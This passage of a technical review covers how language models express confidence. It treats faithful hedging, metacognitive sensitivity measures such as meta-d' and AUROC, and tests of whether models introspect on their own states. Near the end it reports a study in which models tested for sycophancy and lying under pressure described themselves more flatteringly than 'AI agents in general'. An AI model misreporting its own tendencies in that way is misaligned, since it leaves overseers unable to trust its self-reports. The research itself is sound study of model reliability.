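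Eikema and colleagues also looked at the 94 answers out of 932 that became less faithful after this training. Faithfulness fell most on questions where the model was confident but its new wording was too cautious. Because the hedges are based on how much the model's samples agree, the method can't correct an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Reinforcement learning with self-assessment

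Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to state its confidence as a number after each sentence, then have another model convert the numbers into hedges. During training, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer earns a reward, mostly for numbers that match sampling agreement but also for correctness, accuracy-based calibration and format. Training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

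The new element is that the model also has to predict how well its numbers match. If the actual share of sentences with a close match is F and the model predicts P, the researchers calculate

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

For answers with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four numbers match, so that F is 0.75, and its faithfulness advantage is 0.10. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the advantage becomes 0.196. If it predicted 0.05, Z is 0.51 and the advantage becomes 0.151. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, training therefore favours those that the model assessed more accurately.

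The researchers also choose training questions by having the model rate how well its wording matches its confidence on many questions. They train on the 1,000 questions it rated highest and the 1,000 it rated lowest, all from PopQA, and test on ten datasets. The table gives average faithfulness on the revised measure, cMFG*, and average accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy |
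|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| With self-assessment, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With self-assessment, as hedges | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The trained models also outscored larger commercial models that were given a MetaFaith prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. In plots of stated against internal confidence, the trained models did about equally well at all levels of confidence, whereas models fine-tuned on hedges did poorly at low confidence. This is better evidence than the average score that stated confidence follows internal confidence, because a model that hedged uniformly would do poorly at both high and low confidence.

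The size of the gains is less certain. All ten of the starting Llama model's scores exactly match those in the MetaFaith paper, which used the older cMFG measure and the best prompt for each dataset. The researchers may have carried the scores over, and if so, the rise from 0.60 to 0.84 compares two different measures. Self-assessment added 0.07 to ordinary reinforcement learning in Llama but 0.32 in Qwen, where ordinary training had made the model slightly worse. The researchers used the best settings they found for each experiment, so a few more runs might change that comparison.

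Converting to hedges is a separate step, so developers can adapt the wording to an audience without retraining the model. Raters preferred the resulting hedges to those from faithful uncertainty tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to context.

### Rewriting hedges to match accuracy

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also rewrite answers with chosen hedges, but they aim to match the hedges to how often the model is right. They first estimate confidence from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the spread of sampled answers, then adjust the estimate using questions with known answers. A program finds the five phrases closest to the adjusted estimate in a list of hedges, each stored with the range of probabilities that three small models gave it. Another model then rewrites the answer using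 those phrases. On five open models, this cut calibration error by up to 58%.

The paper also reports improving "faithfulness" by up to 66%, but it measures this by how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was correct, not by the model's internal confidence. The two kinds of faithfulness can conflict. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in every sample, and answers with such perfect agreement are right 70% of the time. The method of Yeh and colleagues would add something like "probably", which gives the reader a better idea of the risk. If the judge scores that wording at 0.7, the answer's faithfulness to the model's sampling agreement falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

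## Measuring how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers

A model's stated confidence, whether a percentage or a hedge, can match its internal confidence exactly and still not help a reader, because the internal confidence may be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people. They call monitoring one's own performance metacognition and distinguish it from doing the task. Several papers in 2026 applied their measures to language models, where metacognition means only that a model's confidence tracks its correctness, whatever the mechanism.

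In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate three properties of confidence. Bias is a general tendency to be confident or unsure. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Efficiency is sensitivity relative to how well the person does the task. AUROC measures sensitivity, but it can rise simply because the task is easier.

### Signal detection theory

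Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each review produces internal evidence, a single number that tends to be higher for positive reviews. It also assumes that the numbers for positive and negative reviews form two bell curves with the same spread. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off called the criterion, and it makes mistakes because the curves overlap.

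The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). Nobody needs to see the evidence to calculate it. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive, and

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. With a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, d' is 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05.

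Unlike accuracy, d' doesn't depend on where the criterion is. A model with the same evidence but a tendency to answer "positive" might have a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.50. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to 68%, but its d' would still be 1.05.

### Confidence on right and wrong answers

The same model now says "sure" or "not sure" after each of 100 reviews, half of them positive.

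| | "Sure" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The model outputs "sure" after 56 of 70 right answers, a rate of 0.8, and after 18 of 30 wrong ones, a rate of 0.6. Psychologists call these the type-2 hit rate and the type-2 false-alarm rate, because they measure judgements about one's own answers rather than performance on the task itself, which is type 1. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.60.

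Type-2 d' puts these rates into the earlier formula and gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Fleming and Lau warn against this index because the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong ones don't form bell curves of equal spread. The table shows the effect with calculated values for five ideal observers. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge that uses all the evidence behind its answer and says "sure" whenever the evidence is far enough from the criterion on either side.

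| Accuracy | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | Type-2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.55 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

All five observers monitor their answers as well as the evidence allows, but their type-2 d' ranges from 0.25 to 1.55. It rises with accuracy, and among the three observers with 70% accuracy it also rises as they become more reluctant to say "sure". With many levels of confidence, AUROC does not depend on this reluctance, but it still depends on accuracy. With only two levels, AUROC depends on both, and the three observers with 70% accuracy score 0.59, 0.62 and 0.56.

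### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a correction in 2012. They reasoned that the evidence for an answer limits how good the confidence in it can be. Someone who guesses at random, for example, has no way to tell the lucky guesses from the others. Their measure, meta-d', is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. To calculate it, an investigator

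1. finds d' and the criterion from the answers alone;
2. picks a trial value for meta-d', keeping the criterion in the same relative position, and works out the type-2 rates an ideal observer would have;
3. adjusts the trial value and the cut-offs between confidence levels until these rates fit the observed ones;
4. divides the result by d' to get the M-ratio.

An M-ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers is lost in the confidence ratings. In the example, an ideal observer with a d' of 1.05 that says "sure" after 80% of its right answers also says it after 62% of its wrong ones. The model says it after 60% of its wrong answers, so its meta-d' is about 1.12 and its M-ratio about 1.07. Rates of 80% and 60% are about as good as a two-choice task with 70% accuracy allows, though they look poorly separated.

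The calculation assumes a task with two possible answers, bell curves of equal spread, questions of roughly constant difficulty, and one body of evidence behind both the answer and the rating. The M-ratio falls when evidence is lost, but also when the cut-off for "sure" drifts from question to question, so a low ratio alone can't be used to distinguish these causes. When d' is small, dividing by it can give extreme values, so researchers often analyse the logarithm of the ratio. Researchers have more recently disputed that the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and bias, though it is still the recommended default in one broad comparison of measures.

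### Three models on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports the language model experiment that most closely matches these assumptions. The experiment tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They gave each answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

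| Task and model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment: DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment: Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing: DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing: Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word: GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word: DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
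| Missing word: Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so the stated ratings do not reflect all the evidence behind the answers. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek hardly changed from task to task, but their AUROC rose and fell with d'. Across all nine combinations, the Spearman correlation between AUROC and d' was 0.9. AUROC and M-ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

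The right measure depends on the purpose. A user deciding which answers to check needs a high AUROC, whether it comes from good monitoring or an easy task. An investigator studying how much evidence is lost between the answer and the stated rating needs the M-ratio.

### Open questions

A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has no hit rate or false-alarm rate in the original sense, because the model isn't sorting two kinds of item with two responses. Some researchers work around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this fails because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. In Cacioli's data, the remaining variation in the ratio came almost entirely from differences in spread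 between the evidence for right and wrong answers (Spearman correlation of 0.95).

Even for multiple-choice questions, Dai and Wang calculated d' by splitting the confidence scores at one cut-off and meta-d' by splitting the same scores at another. Their M-ratios therefore don't compare monitoring with performance on the task, which further weakens their case for a scale from 0 to 20. Their AUROC values, from 0.74 to 0.88, don't have this problem.

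One repair is to change the task. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, describe a method that converts multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones before it compares confidence with performance. Cacioli instead uses metacognitive information, a measure that Peter Dayan proposed in 2023 and that works for any kind of question:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

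H is the entropy of correctness, an observer's uncertainty about an answer's correctness before they see the confidence. I is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example with 70 right answers, H is 0.88 bits and the "sure" ratings reduce it by 0.03, so the measure is about 0.03. Small samples produce some apparent information by chance. Cacioli estimates that amount by shuffling the confidence values among the answers, then subtracts it.

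He applied the measure to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using length-corrected token probabilities as the confidence. The full set of 224,000 answers covers two sets of factual questions at seven temperatures. These are the results for the trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Metacognitive information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
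| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The new measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, a simpler measure, on both question sets, so it added little to the comparison of models. It was more useful for comparing subjects, with all four models' confidence least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but left metacognitive information almost unchanged in three of the four models.

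Such results depend on correct marking, as the history of this paper shows. Earlier versions reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim after he checked the marking program against human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. Once he fixed this, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its rank in metacognitive information fell from first to third. The correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information went from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was 0.00 on the other set. When a model is confident in a right answer that is marked wrong, it appears to have made a confident mistake, so marking errors that affect some models more than others can change their ranking.

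### What better separation is worth

If a model declines to answer the half of the questions on which its confidence is lowest, its accuracy on the rest should rise, and rise more when its confidence is more informative. In Cacioli's data, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the tuned Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Ranking all four models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by metacognitive information, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The correlation had been 0.80 with the faulty marking.

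A perfect correlation among four models is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two unrelated rankings of four would match one time in 24. The gain and the measure are also computed from the same answers and confidence values, so some correlation between them is almost guaranteed. The practical point still holds, because Gemma was the most accurate of the four when all answers were counted, but the tuned Llama model was more accurate once the less confident half was removed.

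These figures describe token probabilities, and stated confidence may not perform equally well. A fair comparison uses the same answers and the same measure for both, as in Kim and Kang's experiment, described earlier. Stated confidence did slightly worse there than token probability read in the original prompt, but the choice of prompt for reading token probability made a larger difference.

Training can improve how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) measures confidence as the probability of "Yes" against "No" when a model assesses itself. One model had an AUROC of 0.601 before training, and all the trained models reached about 0.75.

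### Thirty-three models on exam questions

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 MMLU questions from 33 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, about chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The eight Claude models averaged 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, below OpenAI's two open-weight models at 0.79 and 0.80.

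The atlas reports AUROC without adjusting for task performance, so AUROC may rise between versions because the newer model answers more questions correctly. Cacioli tested this by looking at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence on the ones it still got wrong was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's, so most of the gain came from removing errors. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model corrected only 35% of the confident errors, but confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81, which is evidence of better monitoring.

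Stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers better in professional subjects such as law and medicine, where the average AUROC was 0.75, than in formal reasoning and natural science, where it was about 0.66. Easier questions don't explain this, because accuracy was lowest in the professional subjects. An individual model's profile across subjects is much less reliable. With 250 questions per subject group, the typical model made only about 20 mistakes in each group, and when Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the median correlation between a model's profiles on the two halves was only 0.16.

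A parsing error produced a false result for GPT-oss-120B in the first version of the atlas. The program recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found no figure in a reply, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 replies. As a result, the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.53 and called the model's profile anomalous. Without the invented values, the AUROC is 0.80, based on 518 replies.

How well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers also depends on how the model is asked to express it. Twenty of the models had taken an earlier test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their scores on it had no correlation with their AUROC in the atlas (0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the earlier test, but its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.77 on MMLU.

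### Six frontier models and three short texts

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reported a test in which stated confidence was almost useless for identifying right answers. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a few sentences about happiness. Six models matched the texts to the writers' ages and genders and stated their confidence in each match. The accuracy figures below come from the plainest version of the prompt, while the confidence figures and correlations combine four versions.

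| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 68 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 85 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

Lee concludes that stated confidence is a far better indicator of which model gave an answer than of whether the answer is correct. The means and standard deviations in the table support this. Differences between models account for about 60% of the variance in stated confidence, while correctness accounts for at most about 7% within any one model. An application that chose the most confident answer from several models would often choose the one from DeepSeek V4, the least accurate of the six.

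The test is too narrow to show that confidence is uninformative in general. Lee chose the texts because their style suggests the wrong age for the writer, and the 17-year-old's answer is the most formal of the three. A model that relies on style will be most confident where the style misleads it, which would produce negative correlations. With three texts, a correlation may only show that a model is more confident about one text than another. The three matches in each session also depend on one another, so the significance of the weaker correlations is overstated. *The future of metacognition research* points out that a simple correlation between confidence and correctness mixes sensitivity with bias and task performance. The differences in average confidence are more reliable than these correlations.

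### How many answers, and ratios above 1

All of these measures depend on having enough wrong answers. In the example with 100 reviews, the difference between the type-2 rates is 0.20, but its standard error is about 0.10 because one of the rates comes from only 30 mistakes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used 108 two-choice or similar forced-choice questions per model, and one model answered them all correctly, so its AUROC was undefined.

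Servajean and Servajean used simulated data to choose their sample sizes. They gave each model 20,000 sentences for the sentiment task, where a d' above 3 implies only about 5% mistakes, and 10,000 for each other task. Even with 10,000 sentences, the interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the missing-word task ran from 0.58 to 0.81. Lopsided ratings also make estimates less precise, because a cut-off between two confidence levels gives little information if nearly all answers fall on one side of it. Outside the sentiment task the models did not use the whole scale, and Mistral essentially used two of the five levels. Researchers can check for too few mistakes and lopsided ratings by counting the wrong answers at each confidence level before calculating anything.

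An M-ratio above 1 would mean that the confidence ratings contain information that did not go into the answer. This could plausibly happen in a language model when the program samples "Sydney" although the model's scores favour "Canberra". A rating given afterwards could be low because the less likely answer is already in the text. Reasoning between the answer and the rating could have the same effect. But a ratio slightly above 1 can also come from sampling error, as the 1.07 in the example may well do, or from evidence curves with unequal spreads, which Cacioli found in the token confidence of three of his four models. Before interpreting such a ratio, an investigator should therefore check that its interval excludes 1 and that a statistical model allowing for unequal spreads gives the same result.

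### Sensitivity and agreement together

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, that confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, even when it is perfectly calibrated. The model's internal probabilities can have the same problem. If a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.90 and always states 90% confidence, the two agree perfectly, so training it to report its internal confidence more faithfully would not change the AUROC.

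An investigator can detect this by calculating AUROC for the internal and the stated confidence on the same answers, alongside their correlation and distance.

| Internal AUROC | Stated AUROC | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both figures are useful, though they may still differ in level or rest on different information |
| High | Near 0.5 | The stated figure loses information that the internal measure contains |
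| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Even perfect agreement would not help a reader |
| Near 0.5 | High | The stated figure draws on something that the chosen internal measure misses |

In the last case, the investigator should doubt the internal measure before the stated confidence, because a token probability measured with the wrong prompt can do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

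## Testing whether the model reads itself or guesses as an outsider would

A model can state a sensible confidence without using any information about its own state. If asked how likely it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it might reply "80%" because its training text shows that people often confuse Canberra with Sydney. Any well-read person could give the same figure after seeing the question and the answer. Such estimates could still separate right answers from wrong ones. They could even correlate with the model's token probabilities, because questions that look hard usually are hard, and probabilities tend to be lower on hard questions.

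To find out whether a model's stated confidence comes from inside the model, an investigator has to check whether the figure contains information that an outsider with the same text doesn't have. Researchers call access to such information privileged self-access.

### A second model as the outsider

The usual control uses a second model as the outsider. Models A and B answer the same questions, and the investigator records each model's internal confidence, such as its option probabilities. Each model then predicts both its own confidence and the other's from the same text. The table shows invented correlations between these predictions and the internal confidence.

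| | A's internal confidence | B's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by A | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Predictions by B | 0.42 | 0.52 |

If the models read themselves, the higher score in each column should be on the diagonal, where a model predicts itself. Here, A and B each predict themselves better than the other model predicts them, by 0.08 in both cases. Both comparisons are needed. If B were simply the better predictor, it would score higher in both columns, and if A were simply easier to predict, both scores in its column would be high.

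Similarity can also produce a diagonal advantage. Two models trained on different text find different questions hard, and A's general impression of what is hard will fit A best because the same training shaped both that impression and what A finds hard. Suppose the investigator adds A2, a model with the same design and training data as A but a different random starting point. If A2 also predicts A's confidence with a correlation of 0.50, A's advantage over B is no longer evidence of self-access, because A2 has no access to A's activations.

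With many models, the investigator can fit

match(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B),

where match is the correlation between A's predictions and B's internal confidence, similarity is the correlation between the two models' internal confidence, and same is 1 when A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. The self-advantage is c. If the similarity to A is 0.60 for B and 0.98 for A2, a straight line through their scores of 0.42 and 0.50 reaches about 0.50 at a similarity of 1. A's own score is 0.50, so c is about zero. If A had scored 0.58, c would be about 0.08.

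The control can miss real self-access. If A2's activations are nearly the same as A's, A2 might predict A well by reading its own activations. A null result therefore rules out only self-access that gives a model more information about itself than about its near copies.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Much of the later debate concerns an experiment that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking Inward*. They count a model's report about itself as introspection if it is correct and a stronger model that has the first model's training data can't give it. To test this, they asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, they gave a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its completion, which is "u" if the model would write "Fuji". They also asked whether a number the model would give is even, or whether it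 would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a program that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of the target model's behaviour.

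| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The advantage holds in both directions, so differences in general ability can't explain it. More training data didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. In GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

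The test most closely related to confidence was whether models could predict the probabilities of their own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should predict "a" 70% of the time. In a test on animal names, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after it (0 is perfect). Training to predict the other model reduced the gap only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these probabilities. Llama's gains on other properties were smaller.

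After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model works out internally what it would write and then computes the requested property of that answer. They speculate that a model could report confidence in the same way, by turning an 80% probability for an answer into the words "80% confident".

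Such a process would probably fail for outputs too long to work out in one step, and the models did fail on these. They could not beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

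The main weakness of the design is that it doesn't compare closely related models. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so some of the 17-point advantage may come from those differences. The models were also tested after special training, so the result provides little evidence about the chatbots people normally ask for a confidence figure.

### Grammar and word prediction

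Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, added a control for similarity between models. They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without further training. Some differed only in their random starting point, some were base and tuned versions of the same model, and others were unrelated.

Each item in the grammar test was a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured a model's internal preference as the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two sentences. To measure its stated preference, they used eight prompts, some asking which sentence was better English and others asking about one sentence at a time. For every prompt, they compared the log-probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", and when a prompt presented both sentences, they averaged over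 the two orders. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own internal preferences and with those of every other model, using the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

The models did well on grammar by both methods, but their reports correlated only weakly with their sentence probabilities, never above 0.25 even within a single model. Reports matched a model's own probabilities no better than those of versions trained from different random seeds, its base or tuned counterpart, or other models in its family. Only unrelated models matched significantly worse, by 0.03. When the regression included measured similarity between models, this difference reversed, and unrelated models came out 0.05 higher than the model itself. The reversal may occur only because the true relation isn't linear, but the results show no sign that a model has an advantage in reporting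 its own probabilities.

In the second test, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. The last two kinds have no right answer, so models couldn't match one another just by all being correct. The pattern was the same in all four sets, and when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

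These results bear on confidence because many studies compare stated confidence with the same internal measure, token probability. But the prompts asked about good English, and a model answering that question would have no reason to report its own probabilities. The sister-model comparison is also weak on its own. If two seed variants' probabilities had a correlation of 0.95, a model that truly read itself, with a correlation of 0.25, would be expected to match its sister at about 0.24. That difference is smaller than the error of a single comparison on 294 pairs. The evidence against self-access is mostly that models' answers did not consistently match their own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of less similar models. Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better.

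### Reporting the sampling temperature

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

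Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would count a patient as introspecting when they report a fever after reading a thermometer someone else has used on them. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

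They repeated the temperature test on two GPT-4 and two Gemini models, with temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second test, the models had to tell sentences written at clearly low temperatures from those written at clearly high ones. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no more accurately than another model's.

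Temperature is a poor stand-in for confidence because the program applies it to the scores after the network has computed them. The network might detect that a word it supposedly chose had a low probability under its own scores, but its activations don't record the setting directly. The study's more useful lesson for stated confidence is that the model may base its report on the style of its own text, so a model could likewise state 95% because its answer sounds assured.

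### Predicting which answers are right

The evidence closest to stated confidence comes from Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were correct. They measured confidence with a trained version of P(True), not a figure the model stated.

When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models' answers. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it check answers from either model. Qwen answers 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. To remove this advantage, they hid the answers and asked only whether the target model would get the question right. The two models then predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well, and Llama's too. Tests on other models, and tests without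 training, gave similar results.

In one of their main comparisons, Llama, trained to predict whether it would answer correctly, reached an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen, trained on the same task, reached 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" for Llama would be about as accurate. Accuracy therefore leaves little room to detect self-knowledge, and AUROC is a better measure for this comparison.

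Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. On MMLU, it predicted which of Llama 3 70B's answers were right with an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence did. This isn't a fair test of self-access, because the small model was trained for the task and Llama wasn't. But it does show that an outside model trained on another model's track record can predict that model's mistakes much better than the model itself can unaided.

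Predicting correctness is different from reporting internal confidence, however. A model may have private access to its probability for "Canberra" but not to whether Canberra is right, so it could report the probability perfectly and still predict its own mistakes no better than an outsider. The evidence on predicting correctness also includes the cross-prediction results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Binder and colleagues describe as mixed but generally positive, though the null result from Llama and Qwen involves much more capable models.

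### Self-descriptions that fit any model

For a different outside comparison, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models both how often they would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. They ran nine tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and performance on exam subjects, on twelve model versions from six companies. For each test, they correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across situations.

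| Question put to the model | Average correlation, nine tests | Exam subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rate, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Rate of AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Its own rate, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Rate of AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 0.62 |

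A model's answers about itself predicted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not reliably better than smaller ones. Mentioning the model itself mostly made the answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

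The exam-subject column is the nearest to confidence, and it is also where a null result means least. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to each model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam subjects this was only about 0.04, because the models find the same subjects hard. Self-access had almost nothing to add. The test also asked for success rates over whole subjects, while a stated confidence applies to one answer. A model may have no overall picture of how good it is at law and still have usable information about the answer it has just written.

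### Explanations and planted concepts

Two lines of work report positive results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of its decision helps others to predict its behaviour. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

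gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

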